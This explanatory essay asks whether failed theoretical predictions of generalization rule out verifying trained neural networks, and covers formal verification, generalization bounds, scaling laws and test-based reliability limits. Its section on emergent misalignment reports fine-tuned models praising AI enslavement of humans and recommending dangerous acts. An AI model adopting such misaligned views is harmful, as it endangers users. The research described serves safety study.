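# Failed predictions of generalization and the feasibility of verifying AI behavior

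## What is the difference between predicting what training will produce and checking what it produced?

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from training instead of hand-written rules. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs fit the examples well. Image classifiers and chatbots are both made this way, and the larger ones have billions of weights. Nobody fully understands why training works as well as it does. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about finding an explanation, write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks learn so well.

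Someone who wants a mathematical guarantee about how a network will behave can try to predict, from the training recipe, what sort of network training will produce. They can also wait until training is over and check the finished network, or even just one of its answers. Theorists have worked on prediction for decades and have made little progress for large networks. Some people have concluded from this that guarantees about AI behavior are unattainable. Whether that follows depends on how much predicting and checking have in common.

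### The process, the model and the output

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of training: the architecture (which operations the network performs, and in what order), the data, the task (a formula that scores the network's performance on the data), and the learning rule (the formula that updates the weights, plus their starting values and settings such as step size). The starting values are usually random and set by a number called the random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights. The *learning process* is all four ingredients together, including the seed.

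When training stops, the weights stop changing, and the result is a *fixed model*, a particular function f. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can compute f on any input without the training data. For an input x, f gives an *output* y, such as a label for a photograph, a steering command or the text of a mathematical proof.

*Generalization* is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who tastes some papayas, notes the color and softness of each, and wants a rule for telling which papayas in the market are tasty. A learning method A takes the sample of tasted papayas S and produces a rule, A(S). The rule's training error is the share of the tasted papayas that it gets wrong. Its true error is the chance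 that it gets a fresh papaya wrong, which the newcomer cannot observe directly. A rule that only memorized the sample would have a training error of zero but might do no better than a coin toss in the market.

A learner can also get an unlucky sample. Even if 70 percent of the island's papayas are tasty, there is a small chance that the newcomer tried only bad ones, and no method can learn much from that sample. Learning theorists therefore typically prove that the true error of A(S) is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over which examples the learner happened to get.

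Checking a system requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes each specification as a precondition that picks out some inputs and a postcondition that the outputs for those inputs must meet. In one example, an autonomous aircraft uses a network to score every possible maneuver and takes the one with the lowest score. If another aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and one's own is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This specification covers infinitely many combinations of speed, distance and angle, but it is a modest requirement. Albarghouthi points out that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognize a cat correctly, so nobody can prove that a network does it. People can only specify particular properties that they want or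 fear, and he suspects that choosing these properties is harder than verifying them.

*Verification* means establishing that a given object meets a specification. *Formal verification* does this with a mathematical proof that covers every case the specification names. An attempt at formal verification may instead produce a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. Albarghouthi traces the practice to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small program for computing factorials always finishes and gives the right answer.

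A neural network verifier needs little information. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a competition problem as a network, a specification and a time limit. The definition doesn't include training data, a learning rule or a random seed. A tool earns the same points for a correct proof that the network meets the specification as for a valid counterexample.

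### Three claims

With these terms in place, it is possible to set out the claims that people run together when they talk about guarantees for AI.

| Object | The claim in words | The claim in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A learning process A | For most training samples S, the model A(S) has property P | Pr over S [ P(A(S)) ] ≥ 1 − δ |
| A fixed model f | This model f has property P on every input in the set X | ∀x ∈ X: P(x, f(x)) |
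| A single output y | This output y is acceptable for this input x | R(x, y) |

(The symbol ∀ means "for every", and R stands for whatever relation makes an answer acceptable, such as "y is a valid proof of the statement x".)

The claim about a learning process covers all the training samples that someone might have drawn. In learning theory, the property P is usually a low true error, which is an average over the distribution that supplied the data. The claim about a fixed model involves no training samples or averages. It covers a set of inputs, X, in which the rarest input counts as much as the most common. The claim about an output doesn't refer to the model f at all.

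*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why someone might care about that last kind of claim. Bob, a student, asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows the model scores 90 percent on algebra benchmarks, but that average doesn't guarantee that this answer is right. If the model also supplied a proof, and a simple, trusted program accepted it, Bob could rely on the answer whether or not he trusted the model. The paper requires the checking program to reject wrong answers with high probability on every input, no matter which model produced them, even one with unlimited computing power.

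When an AI produces several outputs, checking one does not verify the others. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does express a solution, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two different proofs. The computer's check covers only the code, so the paper needs its own check.

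The three claims are connected, but mostly in one direction. If a theorem showed that most training samples lead to a model that obeys the specification everywhere on X, then the model in hand would probably obey it too, and so would each output it gives for an input in X. But if nobody can prove that theorem, the finished model is no easier or harder to check. Even a proof that most training runs go wrong would only be a reason to expect the model to fail the check.

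It is sometimes possible to verify what a network has learned without having predicted it. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained small network layers to chain family relations together, so that they could answer questions such as whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model with 7 billion weights read the sentences, and the added layer did the chaining. Not every layer learned the rule, but once a layer was trained, two finite checks on its weights could decide whether it would be right on texts of any length. The checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the rule were correct. These proofs assume that the language model has read the sentences correctly and that the family relations contain no loops. Finite checks are enough because Mohsenvand designed the layer, unlike an ordinary network, to amount to a finite table once trained.

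Engineers can know some things about a model in advance by restricting what training can produce, but they still need to check the result. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) tests decision-tree models, not neural networks, of the sideways movement of ground in earthquakes against four physical specifications. The researchers constrained training so that the prediction could move in only one direction as a given input grew, which satisfied one specification. Formal verification of the trained models showed that the other three still failed.

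### A network small enough to check by hand

The smallest useful example needs one building block. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero: ReLU(z) = z if z is at least 0, and ReLU(z) = 0 otherwise. Many modern networks use it. Here is a network with two of them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

The specification requires the output f(x) to stay between 0 and 1 for every x from −5 to 5. A proof by cases can settle whether it does, but testing can't, because there are infinitely many numbers between −5 and 5.

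- **x is below 0.** Both x and x − 1 are negative, so both ReLUs give zero, and f(x) = 0 − 0 = 0.
- **x is between 0 and 1.** The first ReLU gives x. Since x − 1 is zero or negative, the second gives zero. So f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
- **x is above 1.** Both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Every x from −5 to 5 falls under one of these cases, so the network meets the specification.

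The proof holds whether the weights came from training on a million examples or someone typed them in. Suppose training had instead ended at a slightly different function, g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1.1). At x = 2 this gives 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, which is too large, so x = 2 is a counterexample. A theorist might have no idea whether a given training run would end at f or at g, but someone who has the finished network can prove or disprove the property in a few lines. They would have to do this again after every retraining, because the proof for f doesn't cover the next network.

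Working through the cases one at a time soon becomes impractical as the number of ReLUs grows. Each ReLU either passes its input through or gives zero, so two of them allow four combinations, one of which is impossible here because x would have to be below 0 and above 1 at once. Fifty ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, which is more than a thousand trillion.

### The inference

The pessimistic argument can now be put in two lines.

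> **Premise:** Theory could not predict what learning produces.
>
> **Conclusion:** The behavior of what learning produced cannot be verified.

The premise has considerable support. Generalization bounds, the theorems that limit a model's error on new data, are often too coarse for deep learning practice, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) acknowledges. But to get from a premise about learning processes to a conclusion about fixed models and their outputs, the argument needs a further premise, which is missing, that *one can verify a trained model's behavior only if one can first predict it from the learning process*.

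This is false as a general rule, as the two-ReLU network shows. A skeptic could still make the weaker claim that whatever made the predictions fail will also make the checks fail, at least for networks of practical size. A toy example can't settle that, because it depends on why the predictions failed. Simon and colleagues blame complexity and explicitly reject opacity as the cause. Architecture, data and learning rule interact during training in ways that are hard to analyze, although researchers can record every weight along the way. A verifier checking a finished network can ignore that interaction and use the recorded weights, but it still has to cope with the network's size.

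Verification also has problems unrelated to learning theory. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, divides the two jobs between different communities. Machine-learning theorists design learning algorithms, and formal-methods researchers build tools to check systems. The report describes serious difficulties in applying formal verification to large systems, and notes that many properties people care about have no mathematical formula. Ladner and colleagues, who run the competition for these tools, still call neural network verification an open problem. A skeptic may well build a case on these facts, but it would be a different argument from the one above and would need its own evidence.

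*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of proposals, called guaranteed-safe AI, in which a verifier uses a mathematical model of an AI system's surroundings to check the system, or only its output, against a safety specification. The proposals leave open how developers produced the AI, so the guarantee depends entirely on the check. If failed predictions of generalization implied that verification is impossible, the proposals could not work. Otherwise, their success depends on whether the check itself is feasible.

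## What did generalization theory try to predict, and where did it fail?

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that theory could not predict what learning produces. Most of the evidence for this premise concerns one number, the true error of a trained model. Learning theorists wanted a generalization bound, an upper limit on this error computed only from what the learner has: the training error, the number of examples, and some measure of how complicated the available models are. They hoped a good bound would also explain a model's success by showing which ingredient of training keeps the error low.

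### Counting the models

If the newcomer to the island had chosen a papaya rule before tasting anything, the tasted papayas would be a fair test of it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the rule's true error exceeds its training error by more than ε to at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of papayas. With 1,000 papayas and an ε of 5 percentage points, that chance is below 1 percent.

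In practice the newcomer picks the rule after tasting, from some set H of candidates, and may pick one that merely got lucky. The remedy is to add up the chances. If H contains |H| rules, the chance that at least one of them got that lucky is at most |H| · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

> true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

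The bound holds for every rule in H at once, so it applies to whichever rule the learner chooses. A guarantee that training error is close to true error for every rule in a class at once is called *uniform convergence*. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) calls it the earliest and most popular tool for proving generalization. It works well when the class is small. With 1,000 rules, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound adds about 1 percentage point to the training error.

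A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. If δ stays at 0.01 and n at 60,000, the size of MNIST, a standard training set of handwritten digits, the added term is √(22.2 million / 120,000), or about 13.6. Even if the training error is zero, the theorem guarantees only that the network's error on new data is at most 1,360 percent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

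No classifier can be wrong more than 100 percent of the time, so this guarantee holds for any network, including one that guesses. Theorists call such a bound *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too loose to be informative. In practice, quite small networks correctly classify about 98 percent of new MNIST digits. Reducing the added term to 10 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion training examples.

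The likely problem is that |H| counts vast numbers of absurd networks that no training run would ever reach. Theorists therefore replaced it with finer measures of complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the models in H can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best model in H can match labels chosen by coin toss. Other measures use the size of the weights. Theorists hoped that real networks would turn out to be simple by one of these measures.

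### Networks that memorize noise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this hope by training a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, the network fit every training image and got about 86 percent of new images right. They then replaced all the training labels with random ones, so that a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained the same network with the same settings.

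With random labels, the network again fit every training image, but it was right on only 9.8 percent of new images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Another network fit 95 percent of the random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, without any tuning of its settings for the purpose. Networks could even fit images of pure random noise. Training took only a little longer than on real data.

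Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum for a class of models that can fit random labels, so the bound built on it is vacuous. The two CIFAR10 runs used the same architecture, size, optimizer and settings, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on what the runs had in common must hold for both, so it can never guarantee a gap much below 90 points. An explanation of why networks generalize must therefore involve the data.

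Some theorists had attributed generalization to regularization, which means techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that regularization helps but doesn't explain generalization. Without any regularization, accuracy on new ImageNet images fell from 78 to 60 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. With two common regularizers on, the network still fit 91 percent of the random labels. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of what the tested network had. A decade later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the same puzzle, that the learning algorithm generalizes well even though it doesn't have a simple model class.

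### A bound below 100 percent, and its price

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy soon got a bound under 100 percent for a network with far more weights than examples, in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a randomized network. Each time this network classifies an image, it draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution Q, centered near the trained values. The theorist must also fix a second distribution, P, without looking at the training data. In one common form the bound is:

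> average true error of Q ≤ average training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P, and it replaces ln|H| in the bound. If a network still works when its weights change slightly, Q can be spread out, which lowers KL(Q‖P). Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to search for a Q that made the bound small. For a network with about 470,000 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, they obtained an error bound of 16.1 percent. On random labels, the same method gave a bound of 135 percent, which guarantees nothing. This is the right result, because the network had learned nothing that would apply to new images.

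The bound was still almost five times the randomized network's actual test error of about 3.4 percent. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee applied only to the randomized network, and not to the more accurate ordinary network that training had produced, which had a test error of about 1.8 percent.

Complexity measures that don't give tight bounds might still rank networks correctly by how well they generalize. Yiding Jiang, Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, systematically varying width, depth, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and compared the networks using over 40 measures. A useful measure should be larger for networks with a larger gap between training and test error. Several measures based on weight size did poorly, and some tended to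 be larger for networks that generalized better. The most promising measures were related to sharpness, meaning how quickly training error rises when the weights change slightly. They correlated usefully with generalization but did not provide the guarantee theorists had sought.

### Uniform convergence itself comes under suspicion

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave reasons to doubt that finding a better measure would be enough. The first came from an experiment in which they trained five-layer networks on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating on one example at a time. As the number of examples n grew, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but well-known bounds on that error grew roughly as n^0.68. This problem was less severe when training used larger batches.

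Their second reason was a proof. In it, each input has a short informative part, which depends on the label (+1 or −1), and a very long part that is pure noise. The learner multiplies each training input by its label and adds up the results to get its weights. To classify an input, it multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the input and adds up the products. The sign of the total is the predicted label.

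- **A new input.** The informative part contributes 4 in the right direction. The noise overlaps only by accident with the noise in the training data. If there are about a thousand times as many noise dimensions as training examples, this accidental contribution has a typical size of about 1. The learner is almost always right.
- **A training input.** The learner added this very noise to its weights, so the noise overlaps with itself and contributes another 32. The total is about 36, and the learner is right.
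- **A training input with its noise reversed.** Flip the sign of every noise number and keep the label. The overlap now contributes −32, for a total of about −28. The learner is wrong on every such input.

The reversed inputs prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. The theorist may set aside a small share δ of unlucky samples, but must set aside the same ones for every model. A reversed sample is as likely as the original, because noise is equally likely to have either sign. So whichever samples the theorist sets aside, the rest include one on which some model's error is 100 percent, although its true error is nearly zero. The best possible uniform convergence bound is therefore close to 100 percent. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this holds even when H contains only the models that training produces, all of which have low true error.

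They found the same pattern in a ReLU network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were around 60,000 of them, although its error on fresh random points was low.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result appears to conflict with textbooks, which teach that a classification problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* resolves the conflict. Learnability must hold across every possible data distribution, whereas the puzzle concerns one algorithm on one distribution, where a model may generalize without uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter also acknowledge limits to their result. It concerns particular constructed examples, it covers only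 bounds that limit the gap in both directions (as existing techniques do), and explicit regularization might make the approach work. Still, the examples are troubling for anyone who wants a property to hold on *every* input, because they show that a model with almost no average error can fail on a whole set of inputs that look ordinary.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Michael Gastpar, Ido Nachum and colleagues then asked whether tight bounds are possible at all. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. For models with enough weights to fit almost anything, they proved that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight. Intuitively, the same training set and model could arise whether the model has found the real pattern or has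 memorized the answers and will be wrong on other data. The bound is the same in both cases, so it must be far off in one of them. Letting the bound depend on the learning algorithm doesn't fully help, because if the algorithm does well on certain distributions, no bound can be uniformly tight for it. Avoiding the problem requires assumptions about the data, and nobody has a good mathematical description of photographs or English prose.

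### Bounds for language models

Progress since then has come mostly from compression. The theorist can divide δ unequally among the models in H, giving larger shares to those with shorter descriptions. The ln|H| in the simple bound then becomes c · ln 2 for a model that takes c bits to describe. In the MNIST example, the added term drops below 100 percent when c is below about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. A million 32-bit weights take up 4 megabytes, so someone would have to compress the network about 185-fold without ruining its accuracy.

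Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues managed something like this in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), for a language model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They restricted how training could change the weights so that the changes could be described briefly. Language models predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The bound guaranteed that the model's top guess would be wrong at most about 96 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.99 percent for random guessing among the roughly 50,000 possible tokens.

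Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. Since a training set has far more tokens than documents, they could compress models much less and still get non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights, including some in practical use. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Finzi, Sanyam Kapoor and colleagues, explains why the bounds tighten as models grow, if developers increase data in proportion to model size. The number of weights per token stays constant, but larger models' loss varies less from token to token, and storing their weights at low precision degrades them less. Kolter, who had cast doubt on uniform convergence six years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

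There are now non-vacuous generalization bounds for large networks, but they limit only the average error in predicting text like the training text. Nobody can compute them from the training recipe alone, because computing them requires compressing the finished model and measuring its training loss.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who worked on these language-model bounds, thinks the puzzle is overblown. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), he argues that other models, including a high-order polynomial with a mild penalty on its higher-order terms, can also fit noise and yet generalize well on real data. He attributes this to a soft preference for simple solutions within a very flexible class. Long-standing tools such as PAC-Bayes bounds can describe this preference, so in his view the random-label experiment refutes only the older approach of measuring the class as a whole.

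This is a good answer to whether deep learning contradicts learning theory, but it doesn't explain why training finds compressible solutions. Simon and colleagues accept that networks have a bias toward simple functions but point out that researchers have described it precisely only in very specific settings, and don't know which notion of simplicity is the right one. They expect the answer to come from studying training the way physicists study motion, an approach that has had some successes. One concerns sharpness, meaning the steepest curvature of the loss at the current weights. If each training step has size η, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. Simple algebra explains the ceiling. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so if c exceeds 2/η the steps overshoot by more and more. Another success is a recipe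 for scaling up networks that lets engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and reuse it on a wide one.

These are real predictions about training, but none of them covers what a chatbot will do when a user asks it for advice. Simon and colleagues also say that this research favors accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds, so even complete success would produce good forecasts more than guarantees.

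### Forecasting by extrapolation

Without waiting for theory, AI companies train small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to larger ones. They track the loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. According to Simon and colleagues, the loss of models in one architectural family follows a *scaling law*, a power law in computing power, data and network size. In the simplest form, L = a · C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the computing power would cut the loss by about 11 percent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text.

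Scaling laws give the best predictions in this field, but they are empirical. No theory can reliably derive b from the data and architecture, so engineers have to measure it by training models.

Trends over time are even less reliable. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of internal code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line would have badly underestimated the later improvement. A scaling law with steadily growing computing power would have done no better, since it implies that the yearly drop gets smaller.

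The miss doesn't refute scaling laws, because the METR chart relates loss to the calendar, whereas scaling laws relate it to computing power and data for a given kind of model. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and got the delayed gains all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how loss was measured, and notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He thinks an artifact is possible but unlikely. On any of these readings, the forecast failed because nobody outside the company knew what the next training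 setups would be.

A correct forecast of the loss would still leave much unknown. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, cites figures from Kaplan's article comparing the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
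| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss but very different abilities, because later training with rewards adds abilities without changing the pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in capability. OpenAI says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that nobody could have predicted this would happen at that loss. The company expects more transformative abilities at losses around 0.68 to 0.70, but its chief scientist writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

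### Insecure code and bad character

Error rates and losses are averages, but for safety, people care more about what kind of behavior a model has learned. The best-known surprise about this is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples. In each of 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole.

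The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, for example praising the enslavement of humans by AI or recommending something dangerous. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model did not become broadly misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

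*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. The researchers who ran the original experiment knew how the model had been trained. They had taken the training examples from an existing dataset of code written by another AI model, then filtered and edited them, and they could read every one.

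Later work has made the effect easy to reproduce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with questions outside their training topics. Of the 1,344 answers from each model, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent respectively were misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), other researchers have produced the effect with reinforcement learning and even with harmless or unrelated training data, and the measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training setup. Two fine-tuned models can have the same rate on the original eight questions yet be misaligned in quite different ways.

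Forecasting has only partly improved. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in just 2 of 12 open models. Misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, so size accounts for a little under half of the variation. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning early avoided the problem and kept over 90 percent of the task performance. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, reports misalignment in all four of its models on all three harmful datasets. The four had different pretraining, and some had been much better behaved beforehand, but the experiments found no meaningful resistance.

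*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) comes closest to an actual prediction. It used models' internal activity, recorded as they read the test questions before fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterward. The result is encouraging and suggests that much of the eventual behavior is already latent in the starting model. But it is a statistical pattern that was found by fine-tuning models and examining the results, rather than derived from a theory in advance.

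Generalization theory failed to explain or predict models' behavior from the training setup. Nobody could derive from an architecture, a dataset and a learning rule how often a large network would make errors, let alone what sort of character a chatbot would have. Researchers learned these things by running finished models on held-out data, measuring their losses and asking them questions.

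## Does a vacuous bound say anything about one trained model?

A million-weight network whose error rate is guaranteed to be at most 1,360 percent could still be right almost always. Engineers routinely measure how good a particular network is by testing it on examples that weren't used in training. A theorem also gives a bound on the network's error rate from the test results, and this bound is far tighter than most of those theorists compute from training data.

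### The held-out bound

Suppose that after training, someone draws n fresh labeled examples independently from the same source as the training data. These examples had no influence on the weights, so the network is a fixed rule chosen before the examples were drawn. It gets each example wrong independently, with probability equal to its true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the true error exceeds the test error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

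Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

> true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the network gets 200 of 10,000 fresh examples wrong, or 2 percent. For 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.015, so the true error is below about 3.5 percent. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights, so the result would be the same for a network with a hundred weights or a trillion.

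Hoeffding's inequality is a convenient approximation, but it gives a somewhat looser limit than necessary. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using the exact coin-toss probabilities to find the largest true error at which 200 or fewer mistakes would still have at least a 1 percent chance. Here that lowers the limit to about 2.4 percent.

The ln|H| of the training-set bound has disappeared, because there is only one candidate and ln 1 is zero. The difference is easiest to see when the two theorems stand next to each other. In simplified form, with S for the sample on which someone measures the error:

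> **Test data:** for every model f, Pr over S [ true error of f ≤ error of f on S + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ] ≥ 1 − δ
>
> **Training data:** Pr over S [ for every model f in H, true error of f ≤ error of f on S + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) ] ≥ 1 − δ

In the second theorem, the words "for every model" are now inside the brackets. If someone fixes f before drawing S, the only samples that matter are those on which f's error is far below its true error, and their total probability is at most δ. A learner that chooses f after seeing S may pick a model whose error on S is low only by chance, and the ln|H| term allows for that.

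Using training data instead of test data sometimes widens the interval for a rule's true error only slightly. In one of Langford's examples, a rule that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If these are test days, the 90 percent confidence interval for its true error runs from 26 to 50 percent. If they are training days, and the forecaster had given this rule a tenth of the available weight beforehand, the interval runs from 22 to 54 percent. Choosing one rule in ten adds only ln 10, about 2.3, to the numerator, while choosing one network from 2^32,000,000 adds 22.2 million.

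Fresh data can also distinguish the two CIFAR10 networks in Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment, which a bound based only on their shared architecture and settings could not do. At 99 percent confidence, CIFAR10's 10,000 test images put the true error below 16 percent for the network trained on true labels and above 88 percent for the one trained on random labels. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only bounds computed from the training set and the trained model, and the labels of fresh examples are additional information.

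### What a failed proof leaves open

Langford proves that for any sample size and any number of training errors, there is a learning problem on which the training-set bound is almost exactly right, so someone who knows nothing else about the problem can't do much better. But he also points out that other information can help a lot. For example, if every model in H were the same function, the right bound would be the test-set bound, however many copies H contained. A vacuous bound mainly reflects how little the theorist could use about the training run and the data, and is not evidence that the network behaves badly.

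Failing to prove that every model in H generalizes doesn't show that any of them fails to. The random-label network proves that some do fail, but that doesn't settle whether a particular trained model is one of them. That model can still be tested, just as an inspector can load-test a bridge without proving that every bridge the construction firm might have built would hold.

The test-set bound leaves some of the theorists' original questions unanswered. Langford notes that his framework can't predict whether learning will work on a given problem. The model has to be trained first, then tested again on fresh data if it is retrained. Testing also uses up examples that could have gone into training, and for some learning problems those examples would have reduced the error from 50 percent to zero. Nor does a test explain why a model generalizes. Someone who only wants a guarantee about a finished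 model may not mind these limits, provided an average error rate is the kind of guarantee they need.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

For safety, a limit of 3.5 percent is usually far too high, and testers hope to see no failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This upper bound falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. After 300 such operations, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

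Ten thousand clean tests leave room for a failure rate of one in 3,333. If a chatbot answered a billion requests a day, that would allow up to 300,000 failures daily. Getting the limit down to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. (With Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 1.5 billion billion, because that inequality is very loose when errors are rare.)

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone wanted to certify language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The expected wait for the first failure is therefore more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when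 testing 10,000 copies at once.

Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one respect, because a company can run many copies at once and doesn't have to wait for real time to pass. Butler and Finelli describe a similar case, in which a system that receives one input a day in use, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing. They add that the tester must also work out whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. This is likely to be the harder part for a language model. At one second per answer, one person would need 95 years to grade three billion answers. Another model could do the grading, but any kind of failure it never notices would go uncounted.

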